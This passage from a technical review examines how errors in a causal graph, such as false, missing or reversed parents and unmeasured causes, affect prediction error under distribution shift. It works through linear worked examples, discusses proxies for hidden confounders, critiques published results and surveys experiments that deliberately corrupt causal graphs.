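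The tolerance can understate the effect of the first false parent. With no parents missing, the correct graph's advantage over the all-feature predictor at δ = 2 is 1.76. One false parent removes 28 per cent of that advantage, and two remove 63 per cent. The error column is therefore a better guide than the counts to how much the graph still helps.

Several of the counts also depend on differences too small to measure in practice. For example, with two false parents at δ = 1.5, the graph can miss one parent but not two, because the error with two missing is 1.6406, just above the limit of 1.64.

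The column for δ = 1.5 contains an oddity. Adding one false parent raises the number of missing parents that the model can tolerate, from two to three. With three parents missing, the error is 1.75 without the false parent and 1.55 with it. The symptom carries information about everything that affects the disease, including the parents that the graph has left out, and at a moderate shift that information is worth more than the bias that comes with it. Adding s shifted children to the model lowers its error when

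$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2 + r b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{s}$$

For one child, the condition is δ² < 2 + r/4. At δ = 1.5, the false parent helps if at least two parents are missing. At δ = 2, it doesn't help even if all eight are missing.

This compensation makes it risky to repair a graph one error at a time. Suppose the graph misses three parents and falsely lists one symptom, and a reviewer notices only the symptom. Removing it makes the graph more accurate, but at δ = 1.5 it raises the prediction error from 1.55 to 1.75, above the all-feature predictor's 1.64. At δ = 2 the same correction lowers the error from 2.26 to 1.75.

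### Parents that differ, correlate or shift

So far the parents have been equally important, independent of each other and unshifted. Relaxing these assumptions changes the count, sometimes by a lot.

If the parents have unequal effects, rb² becomes the sum of the variances that the missing parents contribute. Suppose one parent contributes 1 and the other seven contribute 1/7 each, so the total is still 2. With one symptom and δ = 2, the missing parents may contribute at most 0.5 in total. The graph can then miss any three of the weak parents, but not the strong one. Weak effects are generally harder to detect, so a graph learned from data probably misses weak parents more often than strong ones. This may not hold for a graph drawn by experts, since they can overlook a strong cause that nobody has studied.

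If the parents are correlated, those still in the model partly predict the missing ones. When every pair of parents has a correlation of 0.5, and each parent keeps its variance of 1 and coefficient of ½, the first missing parent adds 0.14 to the mean squared error instead of 0.25. Later ones add more, because fewer parents remain to predict them and the missing parents vary together. Losing all eight adds 9, compared with 2 for independent parents. With one symptom, the tolerance at δ = 2 stays at two missing parents, but at δ = 3 it falls from seven to five.

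When the remaining parents stand in for a missing one, their coefficients no longer match their causal effects. Suppose one parent is missing and the other seven all rise by one standard deviation in the test domain. The model then adds an extra 0.44 to its prediction to account for the missing parent. This is almost exactly right if the missing parent rises with the others. If it doesn't, the squared error grows by 0.19, which is more than the error originally added by omitting the parent. A change in the relationship among the causes can therefore make the model's predictions worse, which would not happen with a correct graph.

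The tolerance falls most when the missing parents shift. Suppose each of the r missing parents rises by one standard deviation, which raises the target by ½ per parent. The model misses this entire increase, which adds r²/4 to its squared error, on top of the r/4 from the lost variance. With one symptom, the tolerance at δ = 3 falls from seven missing parents to two, and at δ = 2 from two to one. If the missing parents shift in random directions, their effects partly cancel, and the tolerance at δ = 3 is three.

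A sound method can miss a parent, as in the example from Kostin and colleagues with two parents and two children. Suppose the two training domains differ only in the first parent. Invariant causal prediction then identifies only that parent, because the analyst cannot tell from these data whether the second one matters. In the test domain, both parents and one child shift by t. The resulting model includes no false parents, but its error is 2 + t², whereas the all-feature model's is still 1/3 + t²/9. The all-feature model is better at every t, so the tolerance for missing the second parent is zero.

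A false parent can offset such a shift or make it worse, depending on the shift's direction. In the earlier case of one symptom, two missing parents and δ = 2, the false symptom gave an error of 2.04. If the two missing parents also rise by one standard deviation each, the symptom rises with the disease, and the model picks up part of the increase. Its error falls to 1.24, lower than the all-feature predictor's 1.5. If the two parents drop by the same amount instead, the error rises to 3.16.

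### Small samples

With limited data, each extra feature adds estimation error. For least squares with normally distributed features and no intercept, fitting p features to n patients multiplies the expected error by (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) if the test patients resemble the training patients.

When data is limited, false parents that are irrelevant to the target increase expected error, though they would not with unlimited data. With 50 patients, a model using the eight true parents has an expected error of 1.20. Adding ten irrelevant features raises it to 1.58, while leaving out one true parent raises it only to 1.46. An analyst with little data therefore has a reason to prefer a sparse graph, even if it might omit a weak cause.

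This can lower or raise the tolerance. With 20 patients, one symptom and δ = 2, the all-feature predictor's expected error is 2.05. A parent-only predictor does better with one parent missing (1.98) and worse with two (2.19), so the tolerance falls from two missing parents to one. At δ = 3, the tolerance rises from seven to all eight, because the all-feature predictor's weight on the symptom is a noisy estimate and a strong shift magnifies that noise.

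### Is there a published bound?

No theorem seems to exist that bounds the increase in prediction error under shift using only the number of wrong arrows in the causal graph. The examples above show why such a bound is impossible. A single false parent can add an unlimited amount of error, while ten irrelevant ones add none if there is enough data. Any useful bound has to include the sizes of the effects and of the shift.

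A bound based on errors in the whole graph would also be very loose, since many of those errors don't affect the target's parents. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (2014) makes a similar point about estimating causal effects. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) proposes comparing the distributions that the true and estimated models imply after an intervention, instead of comparing their arrows. This accounts for effect sizes but, like Peters and Bühlmann's graph distance, it isn't specific to one target.

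The closest result about prediction is the theorem of Kostin and colleagues mentioned earlier, under which a feature set's error in a linear model either stays constant or grows with the square of the shift. Which of these happens depends on the causal graph, with a node added for the shift and arrows from it into every variable whose mechanism changes. The error stays constant if the chosen features d-separate this node from the target, meaning that they block every path by which it could carry information about the target. Otherwise the error grows, apart from exceptional parameter values. Errors in an estimated graph therefore don't affect stability if the features it selects still meet this condition in the true graph, however many arrows are wrong.

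Several other results concern neighbouring questions:

- *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) considers the independence relations that a target's true causal features satisfy. If a predictor violates one of them, then in some possible domain its error is higher than in others. The theorem doesn't say how much higher, or how likely that domain is.
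- *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) does give a numerical bound, for an analyst who estimates a treatment's effect while controlling for too few variables. The resulting error is at most proportional to the strength of the remaining dependence between the treatment and the omitted variables. The number of omitted variables doesn't appear, just as rb² matters above and r alone doesn't.
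- Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, start from a collection of plausible graphs and compute the range of causal effects compatible with them. An analogous range for prediction error would be close to what a user needs, but their method covers causal effects only.
- *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) evaluates a classifier's error in a new domain, which is the right quantity, but takes the causal diagram as given.

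Bounding a predictor's error over a set of plausible graphs would combine the last two approaches and answer the question more directly than counting arrows. The bound would probably be wide, since reversing a single arrow in the lung example raised the error from 1 to 2.75.

### The stable blanket

Until now every false parent that was a child of the target has also been a child that shifted. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* shows what changes when some children don't. It calls the best stable feature set the stable blanket and gives a recipe for finding it from a correct graph:

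1. Mark every child of the target whose own mechanism changes between domains.
2. Discard these children and everything downstream of them.
3. Keep the target's parents, the remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

If the target's mechanism is the same in every domain, the relationship between this set and the target is stable. The paper proves that no other set with a stable relationship to the target gives a lower average squared error across the domains.

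Children that survive the second step are safe to use, and a graph that wrongly calls them parents does no harm. It actually improves the predictor. Return to the model with four symptoms and no missing parents, but suppose that only two of the symptoms shift, by δ = 2. Now compare graphs that each contain two false parents:

| False parents | Error at δ = 2 |
|---|---|
| None (correct graph) | 1.00 |
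| The two unshifted symptoms | 0.33 |
| One unshifted and one shifted | 0.78 |
| The two shifted symptoms | 2.11 |
| All four (same as all-feature) | 0.84 |

The correct graph predicts worse than the all-feature predictor here, because including the two stable symptoms reduces error more than including the two shifted ones increases it. Prediction error is lowest when the graph wrongly includes only the two stable symptoms as parents. Even if that graph also loses all eight true parents, its error is 0.43, which is no worse than the all-feature predictor's. Prediction error is highest when the two false parents are the shifted symptoms instead. All three of these graphs have two false parents, so the number of false parents barely predicts the result.

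The third step of the recipe also matters. Suppose that in the lung example air pollution (Z) also makes people cough, without affecting the disease, so that C = Y + Z + η. The cough's mechanism is the same at both hospitals, but average pollution is higher by t at the second. If the graph's only mistake is to list the cough as a parent, the error there is 2/3 + t²/9, where the second term arises because the extra coughing raises the model's predictions of disease. The error exceeds the correct graph's error of 1 when t is above 1.73. Adding pollution as a second false parent lets the model subtract its effect on the cough, which lowers the error to ½ at every t.

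Kostin and colleagues note that adding a parent of the target to a stable set leaves the set stable, so each known parent belongs in every largest stable set, whatever shifts. With enough data and every cause measured, including a true parent is always right. But whether to include a child depends on facts about the next domain that even a perfect graph of the training domain doesn't contain.

How often this matters depends on how many children shift. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* simulates 1,000 random linear systems with eleven variables, in which four randomly chosen features shift. The shifts were up to ten times as strong in the test domains as in training. In 542 of the systems, no shift made any useful feature unstable, so the stable blanket was the same as the Markov blanket, the set that makes all other features redundant. Most methods performed about equally well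 in those systems.

In the other 458 systems, the two sets differed. The paper's method, stabilised regression, averages over models that are both accurate and stable across the training domains, and in these systems it predicted better than methods that ignore stability. The simulation had no parent-only predictor, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the stable children add beyond the parents. It does show that even a shift in two fifths of the features may not harm the all-feature predictor. The proportion of systems where the two sets differ depends on how the simulation drew its graphs, and real systems may be less sparse or shift in more places.

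The recipe assumes that the graph has no loops and that every relevant variable is measured. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends it to systems with loops or unmeasured variables. Variables in a feedback loop, such as price and supply, play a similar role in the graph, so the analyst has to treat them as one unit.

Hidden variables are a bigger problem. If there are hidden common causes, shifts must not act directly on the target, and they must also not act on any variable connected to it through a chain of those causes. Dropping the hidden variables from the feature set can make the remaining set unstable, and the analyst may have to add features that aren't directly connected to the target to restore stability. Xiang shows that for some graphs, no set of measured features has a stable relationship with the target.

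## What changes when some causes were never measured?

The calculations so far assume that the data include every direct cause of the target, even if the graph is missing the edge between them. Real datasets usually lack some direct causes. Suppose neither hospital in the lung example records smoking. A graph that lists dust as the only measured parent of the disease is then correct, but the parent-only predictor can still fail at the second hospital.

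### Why the measured parents may not be enough

Write C for the measured parents and U for the unmeasured ones. In domain e, the distribution of the target given the measured parents is

$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\, P_e(U \mid C)\, dU$$

The first factor describes how the causes produce the target and is the same in every domain. The second describes how the unmeasured causes are distributed among people with the same values of the measured ones, which can differ between hospitals. Zuo and Wang use this formula to explain why causal predictors often do worse than expected. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of average for a hidden variable that affects both the features and the target.

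The simplest failure occurs when the average of U changes. For example, heavier smoking at the second hospital raised the dust-only model's error from 2 to 11. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) gives a similar linear example, in which the average of a hidden cause changes over time.

The link between measured and unmeasured causes can also change. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) notes that hidden confounding between the target and its parents can make their relationship unstable even for the true parent set. Suppose dust and smoking have a correlation of 0.5 at the first hospital. Least squares then gives dust a coefficient of 1.5, which includes part of smoking's effect. If dusty workplaces near the second hospital have banned smoking, so that the correlation there is −0.5, the dust-only model's error is 2.75. Predicting average severity for every patient would give a lower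 error of 2, even though dust is a true direct cause.

The target's relationship with its measured parents can stay stable even when some causes are unmeasured. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) characterises the graphs in which this happens, considering both hidden variables that lie between measured ones and those with no causes of their own in the graph. If dust causes inflammation and inflammation causes the disease, inflammation can go unmeasured as long as dust produces it in the same way everywhere. Unmeasured smoking also leaves the relationship stable if its distribution among people with a given dust exposure is the same at both hospitals, in which case it acts as extra noise.

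### When a proxy helps and when it hurts

If a cause is unmeasured, a non-causal feature may be the only source of information about it. Zuo and Wang give the examples of laboratory measurements, which reflect a patient's physiological state, and survey answers, which reflect local conditions. Dropping such proxies lowers accuracy as long as their link to the hidden cause is intact. A new assay or a change in reporting practice can weaken that link.

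Their running example has one measured parent, C₂, one unmeasured parent, C₁, and a proxy X:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. X is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. The parent-only predictor uses C₂, and the all-feature predictor uses C₂ and X.

Adding C₂ to X leaves C₁ + ε_X, a noisy measurement of the hidden cause. Least squares multiplies this measurement by

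$$\beta = \frac{V_1}{V_1 + \bar q}$$

where V₁ is the variance of C₁ in the pooled training data and q̄ is the average variance of ε_X there. Let μ₀ be the training mean of C₁. The two prediction errors are then

$$\text{C}_2 \text{ alone: } (C_1 - \mu_0) + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad \text{with X: } (1-\beta)(C_1 - \mu_0) + \varepsilon_Y - \beta\varepsilon_X$$

So the proxy removes a share β of the error due to C₁ and adds some noise of its own. Let s_X and s₂ be the standard deviations of X and C₂ in test domain e, and μ_e the mean of C₁ there. If C₁ still has variance 1, the mean squared error of C₂ alone minus that of C₂ with X is

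$$\Delta_e = 2\beta - \beta^2 (s_X^2 - s_2^2) + \beta(2-\beta)(\mu_e - \mu_0)^2$$

C₂ alone predicts better exactly when this is negative, which means

$$s_X^2 - s_2^2 > \frac{2 + (2-\beta)(\mu_e-\mu_0)^2}{\beta}$$

If the training data contain no shifts, V₁ and q̄ are both 1 and β is one half. The error is 2 for C₂ alone and 1.5 with the proxy. The left-hand side of the condition is 2 in training, and the right-hand side is 4 when the mean of C₁ hasn't moved, so C₂ alone does better only if the test domain adds noise to X with a variance of more than 2. The threshold is the same for extra noise in the cough score, and it follows from the same one-half rule, because at that point the best weight on X + C₂ has fallen from ½ to ¼.

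Zuo and Wang consider three shifts. With unshifted training data, the formulas give these errors:

| Shift in the test domain | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| Noise of variance δ² added to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance δ² added to X | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

When the mean of C₁ shifts, X shifts with it and the all-feature predictor captures half of the change, so the proxy helps more as the shift grows. Noise on C₂ doesn't affect either error, because it enters X with the opposite sign and cancels in the sum X + C₂. Of the three shifts, only noise on the proxy can reverse the ranking, and it does so at δ = 1.41.

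Some shifts outside this list can also reverse it. One is a shift in the mean of X itself, for which the threshold is again 1.41. Another is a large fall in the variance of the hidden cause, C₁, in the test domain. X is then mostly noise, but the predictor still gives it the old weight. If β is one half and nothing else changes, C₂ alone predicts better once the variance of C₁ is below one third.

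This last case matters for a common assumption in work on proxies. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) assumes a "latent shift", meaning that only the distribution of the hidden confounder changes, while everything else keeps the same distribution given that confounder. The proxy therefore depends on the confounder in the same way as before, but a predictor with fixed weights can still do worse by using it. Extra variance in C₁, by contrast, makes the proxy more useful. Here, extra noise in C₁ and extra noise in X change the distribution of the measured features in exactly the same way, so the features alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

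Zuo and Wang also simulated the example, with training data that already contained all three shifts at strengths from 0 to 4. By their formula, β is then about 0.46, and C₂ alone does better only when the standard deviation of the added noise exceeds about 1.97, instead of 1.41. As with the pooled hospitals earlier, varied training data raise the break-even shift. Averaged over 60 test domains, the mean squared error was 3.38 for C₂ alone and 2.29 with the proxy. The size of this difference depends heavily on the choice of test domains, because a third of them shifted the mean of C₁, the case in which C₂ alone does worst.

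Searching for a stable feature set doesn't solve the problem. When the mean of C₁ differs between training domains, the expected value of Y given C₂ depends on μ_e, and so does the expected value of Y given both C₂ and X. A method that accepts only stable sets therefore rejects every feature set and predicts the training average, which has a higher error in every domain than predicting from C₂ alone. Zuo and Wang instead propose an algorithm for deciding in each new domain whether to use the proxy.

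Using a proxy during training can also make the predictor less sensitive to a hidden variable. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) gives the example of an unrecorded socioeconomic variable that affects both current health and a later health outcome. A single noisy proxy for this variable is enough to protect a linear model against shifts of bounded size. But the proxy protects against a smaller set of shifts than the variable itself would, and how much smaller depends on the proxy's noise, which one can't estimate from the data.

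### Unmeasured, or measured but missing from the graph?

The parent-only predictor is the same whether nobody recorded smoking or the graph left it out. The difference lies in the all-feature predictor, which still has smoking as a feature in the second case. In the first, it has to infer smoking from the cough, and it raises the cough's weight from ½ to ⅔. These are the errors in the lung example:

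| Second hospital | Dust only | All features, smoking measured | All features, smoking unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Average smoking higher by 3 | 11 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Cough scores higher by 3 | 2 | 2.75 | 4.67 |

If smoking shifts, the all-feature predictor is far better in both cases. If the cough scores shift, it does worse when smoking is unmeasured, because it then relies on them more.

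The break-even shift in the children can be compared in the same way. Take the earlier model, in which each of eight independent parents contributes variance b² to the target. If r parents are unmeasured and don't shift, both predictors treat them as noise. The formula for a correct graph then applies with σ² + rb² in place of σ²:

$$\delta^2 = \sigma^2 + rb^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

With one symptom, unit noise and b² = 0.25, this gives the middle column below. The last column repeats the earlier results for parents missing from the graph.

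| Parents affected | Unmeasured | Measured but missing from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 3.16 |

An unmeasured parent raises the break-even point by less than a measured parent missing from the graph, because it makes both predictors worse. Each missing parent in the earlier formula counts 1/w² times as much as an unmeasured one, which is four times as much here.

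An unmeasured parent doesn't count as a graph error, but it changes how many errors the predictor can tolerate. If four of the eight parents are unmeasured, then at δ = 2 the graph can miss only one of the other four, compared with two when all eight are measured. At δ = 3 it can miss all four, because the all-feature predictor relies so heavily on the symptom that even predicting the average severity does better.

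An analyst who suspects that the graph omits a measured parent can add that feature to the model. If the cause was never measured, the analyst can only collect it, use a proxy, or accept that shifts in it can affect the predictor.

### Does hidden confounding explain why all-feature models do well?

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that it does. In their account, unmeasured variables that affect both the features and the target differ between domains, and non-causal features help because they carry information about these variables. (*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) looks for the explanation in the benchmarks instead.)

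They used eight tabular prediction tasks, including hospital readmission, income and food-stamp receipt. They trained two ordinary models, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and a neural network, and three methods designed to withstand shifts, Group DRO, IRM and VREx. Each used three nested feature sets from Nastl and Hardt: features that are clearly causal, those plus the arguably causal ones, and all features. Average accuracy in the test domains, in per cent, was:

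| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

All five methods did better with all features than with the causal ones alone. But for XGBoost, the arguably causal features account for 6.8 points of the gain and the remaining features for only 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining features lowered accuracy. If the benefit came mainly from clearly non-causal proxies, one would expect the remaining features to add more. A causal set that leaves out true parents explains the pattern at least as well, and that is a graph error, not a measurement problem. The proxy explanation is still possible, because some arguably causal features may be proxies themselves. The averages come from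 five random hyperparameter settings per model and task, not tuned models, so the small differences deserve little weight.

XGBoost's lead over the other methods may have other explanations. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mentions variance reduction, feature selection and the handling of missing variables as partial reasons why boosting does well.

The direct evidence for hidden confounding is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift between domains using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. All four were above zero in every task, and the researchers take this as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in how the target arises could produce the same result. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Those rules could count as either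 an unmeasured cause or a changed mechanism, and the data wouldn't distinguish the two.

The estimates themselves also have a problem. "Concept shift" here means how much the domain reveals about the target once the features are known. A yes-or-no target carries at most 1 bit of information, yet the estimated concept shift is between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight tasks. The four quantities must also satisfy an identity, the chain rule. With E for the domain,

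$$I(X;E) + I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y)$$

For food stamps, the other three estimates imply a concept shift of about 0.05, not the reported 2.12. These numbers can't show how common hidden confounding is. The language model GPT-4o generated a list of possible confounders for each dataset, but these are hypotheses, not evidence.

The main theorem has a related flaw. It gives a formula for the information that a model's predictions carry about the target under hidden confounding, from which Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn domain-specific relationships. If the features cause the target, the proof relies on two inequalities, where φ is the representation that the model computes from the features:

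$$I(\phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\phi;E), \qquad I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \phi)$$

By the chain rule, I(φ;E | Y) − I(φ;E) equals I(Y;E | φ) − I(Y;E). The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both hold only if it is zero. The theorem is therefore true only in that case. When the target causes the features, the proof has the same problem with the signs reversed. Both pairs of inequalities still appear in the conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*.

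Even a repaired theorem would have little bearing on parent-only regression, because constant errors don't change mutual information. If every prediction at a hospital is too low by 3, the predictions are just as informative, but their squared error is higher by 9. That kind of error largely determines the break-even shift. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme case, in which a classifier that is always wrong about a yes-or-no target has the highest possible mutual information with it.

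Their synthetic experiment is more relevant, since it measures squared error. A hidden variable U affects a feature X, the target and up to 20 proxies:

$$X = 0.3U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X - 2U + \text{noise}, \qquad X_i = 0.1U + \text{noise}$$

The mean of U is −2 or 2 in the training domains and 0 or 4 in the test domains. X is the only measured parent, so the parent-only predictor is a regression on X alone. Although X has an effect of +1 on the target, the fitted slope is negative because high values of X tend to occur with high values of U. Adding proxies reduced the test error. If all the noise variances are 1 and U also has variance 1 within each domain, the equations give a slope of −1.07 and an average test error of 22.4 for X alone. Under the same assumptions, the model with X and all 20 proxies has an average test error of 11.8.

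So the argument does carry over to parent-only regression when only the hidden variable shifts. But the experiment never disturbs the proxies themselves. If all 20 proxies also shifted together by 0.4 (less than half a standard deviation of each proxy's noise), up or down with equal probability, the same equations would give an expected error of 22.5, eliminating the whole advantage.

Reddy and colleagues also state that adding informative non-causal features always reduces concept shift. This claim, too, requires the domain to affect the proxies only through the hidden variable. When noise on X is the only shift in Zuo and Wang's example, the relationship between Y and C₂ is stable, and adding X makes it unstable. Reddy and colleagues' definition of an informative feature also excludes anything the target causes, so their result doesn't apply to symptoms such as the cough.

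## What do corrupted graphs cost in experiments, and how faulty are real ones?

The tolerances above come from linear equations with invented numbers. Researchers have also deliberately corrupted causal graphs they knew to be correct and measured the effect. Only some of these experiments involve prediction under shift, but together they show which kinds of error matter. The amount of error to expect in practice is harder to establish, because nobody knows the true graph for real data.

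### Choosing among trained models with a damaged graph

Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, used graphs to select models rather than features. They generated random graphs of 4 to 64 variables, simulated data from each graph and picked one variable as the target. For each dataset, they trained 100 neural networks of the same design on all the other variables. They then ranked the networks on held-out data in two ways, by prediction error alone and by prediction error combined with agreement with the graph, and kept the top tenth of each ranking.

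To measure agreement, they replace the target's true values with a network's predictions and calculate how well the altered data fit the graph. Before calculating the fit, they delete every arrow that leaves the target, so the target appears in only one term of the score. That term measures how much the predictions still vary once the target's parents are known. A network that relies on a symptom makes different predictions for patients whose causes have the same values, so it gets a poor score.

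In the test data, the noise in at least one variable had mean 1 and variance 2, instead of mean 0 and variance 1. This is a moderate shift. In the lung example, the same change to the cough noise would raise the all-feature predictor's error from 0.5 to 1, the same as the parent-only predictor's. Networks selected with the true graph had lower error on the shifted data than networks selected by prediction error alone.

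Removing arrows from the graph reduced this benefit, though an incomplete graph still helped. Random removal takes away, on average, the same share of the target's parents as of all arrows, so the result is some evidence about the effect of missing parents. But the damage is more limited here than for a parent-only predictor, which can only predict the average once it has no parents left. With every arrow gone, this method still selects networks by prediction error, and those networks use all the features.

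When Kyono and van der Schaar added or reversed arrows into the target, however, error under shift rose with the Hamming distance from the true graph. They pooled the added and reversed arrows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a false parent from that of a lost one. They also show the results only as curves and don't state how many graph errors it takes before the graph stops helping. The weight on agreement with the graph depended partly on test performance, so the reported benefit may be larger than a user would get.

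They also tried the method on four public datasets and a database of 46,817 heart-failure patients from 30 studies. They built the graphs for these data from prior knowledge and a discovery algorithm, so the graphs probably contained errors. Using these graphs to select models still improved predictions on unfamiliar data, which suggests that a faulty graph can help choose among all-feature models.

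### What happens when the symptoms stop working

*PRISM* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares feature sets more directly. PRISM is a method for releasing synthetic records, such as those of hospital patients, with enough added noise to protect each individual's privacy. The noise grows with the number of relationships the synthetic data must preserve, so the method concentrates on the features that matter for one prediction target.

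The simulated data have a yes-or-no target with two parents and ten children, like a disease with two causes and ten symptoms. Each parent takes one of three values, and higher values make the disease more likely. Another ten features are pure noise. In training, each symptom is wrong for 10 per cent of patients. In one test domain it is wrong for 50 per cent, so it predicts no better than a coin flip. In a second experiment, the distribution of the parents shifts while each symptom stays wrong for 15 per cent of patients.

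Asiaee and colleagues trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on data from the original simulation. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Features preserved | Symptoms become random | Symptoms stay reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The two parents | 0.73 | 0.71 |
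| Parents and symptoms | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Features most correlated with the target | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The model with parents and symptoms did almost as badly as the one with features chosen by correlation, even though it had both true causes. The simulation's equations show why. A symptom that is wrong 10 per cent of the time changes the log-odds of the disease by ln 9, or about 2.2, in one direction or the other. Switching one symptom from absent to present therefore raises the log-odds by 4.4. Moving both parents from their lowest to their highest values raises them by only about 3.3. A well-fitted model thus ranks patients by their number of symptoms and uses the parents only to break ties:

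$$\text{AUC} = P(K_1 > K_0) + 0.73 \, P(K_1 = K_0)$$

K₁ is the number of symptoms in a random patient with the disease, and K₀ is the number in a random patient without it. When the symptoms are coin flips, the two patients tie 18 per cent of the time, so the AUC is 0.41 + 0.73 × 0.18 = 0.54. The measured values are slightly lower, probably because the privacy noise gives the symptoms unequal weights and leaves fewer ties.

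The same reasoning gives the cost of graph errors that Asiaee and colleagues did not test. These figures assume plenty of data and no privacy noise:

| Features used | AUC when symptoms are random |
|---|---|
| Both parents | 0.73 |
| Both parents and the ten noise features | 0.73 |
| One parent | 0.66 |
| Both parents and one symptom | 0.61 |
| One parent and one symptom | 0.58 |
| Both parents and all ten symptoms | 0.54 |

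Wrongly including one broken symptom does more harm than leaving out half of the true parents, and more than half as much harm as including all ten symptoms. In the linear model with four symptoms, one false symptom removed only 28 per cent of the advantage. It got exactly half of the total weight there, whereas here it gets more weight than both parents combined.

In this simulation, the causal-feature predictor can tolerate one missing parent out of two. With one missing, its AUC is still above the all-feature model's 0.54, but with both missing it is 0.50.

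The test is extreme, though. Turning every symptom into a coin flip removes all of its information, and Asiaee and colleagues tried nothing between that and reliable symptoms. According to the equations, the all-feature model ranks patients better than the parent-only model until about 44 per cent of symptom readings are wrong. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, the threshold is about 40 per cent. The thresholds are this high because the errors in the ten symptoms are independent and partly cancel, as separate shifts did in the linear model. PRISM's result is strong evidence that a parent-only predictor can win by a wide margin, but weak evidence that it will do so at a typical new hospital.

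### Damaged graphs in other tasks

Several experiments damage graphs more systematically, but they measure something other than prediction under shift. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, the attribution method mentioned earlier, has the most detailed figures. One of its tests simulates gene activity in developing cells, and the task is to identify the genes that drive the development. A score of 0 corresponds to a random ranking of the genes and 100 to a perfect one. With the correct graph, the method scores 97.8. Damaging the arrows among the driving genes gives these scores:

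| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows does more harm than removing half of them. Which arrows are changed matters just as much. Reversing or removing even three quarters of the arrows among background genes, which play no part in the development, left the score between 96.4 and 98.0.

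Rabaey, De Boom and Demeester (2022), in *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy*, found a similar difference between additions and removals on a much smaller problem. They trained models on 100 simulated patients to estimate conditional probabilities in a standard teaching example about lung disease, which has seven yes-or-no variables, and they added or removed one arrow at a time. An added arrow seemed to do no harm, because it only allows for a dependence that may not exist. A removed arrow made the estimates less stable from one sample to the next, because it can force the model to treat two related variables as independent. The test questions concerned the same population as the training data, so there was no shift.

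In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train a single large model on many simulated datasets so that it can estimate the effects of interventions in a new dataset without further training. The user can also supply a table that marks each variable as a direct or indirect cause of another, as not a cause, or as unknown.

They corrupted this table either by flipping some of the entries, so that "cause" became "not a cause" and the reverse, or by marking the same share of entries as unknown. Accuracy fell quickly with flipped entries but only gradually with unknown ones.

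Their simplest example shows why. A treatment affects an outcome, but the data fit either causal direction equally well. Without information about the direction, the model gives each possibility half the weight, but if it is given the wrong direction, it predicts that the treatment has no effect, and no amount of data of this kind will correct the error. Training probably also contributes to the contrast, because it included tables with hidden entries but none with false ones.

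Reuter and colleagues conclude that an analyst who is unsure of a causal relationship should leave it unspecified. A parent-only predictor can't do this, because it either includes or excludes each feature, and excluding a doubtful one has the same effect as declaring that it isn't a cause. The closest equivalent is a predictor that gives doubtful features partial weight, like the compromise on the cough score above.

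### Why added arrows look harmless in some experiments

False arrows hardly matter in the gene and lung-disease experiments, but a false symptom ruins the predictor in PRISM. These results are consistent because a false parent does harm only if the model gives it substantial weight and its relationship to the target changes.

Neither condition holds in the experiments that only add arrows. *Causal Integrated Gradients* and Rabaey and colleagues both avoid creating loops when they add arrows, so a symptom can't become a false parent as long as the true arrows stay in place. The added parents are therefore irrelevant, like occupation in the lung example. *Causal Integrated Gradients* also suggests that the weight on a false arrow shrinks towards zero in training. In the PRISM simulation, adding all ten noise features doesn't hurt performance when there is enough data, but adding one broken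 symptom lowers the AUC from 0.73 to 0.61.

Reversed arrows can meet both conditions, as the reversed cough arrow did in the lung example. They are the error that someone building a parent-only predictor should worry about most, but the experiments exclude them. The finding that added arrows are harmless in other tasks is therefore not much reassurance for that person.

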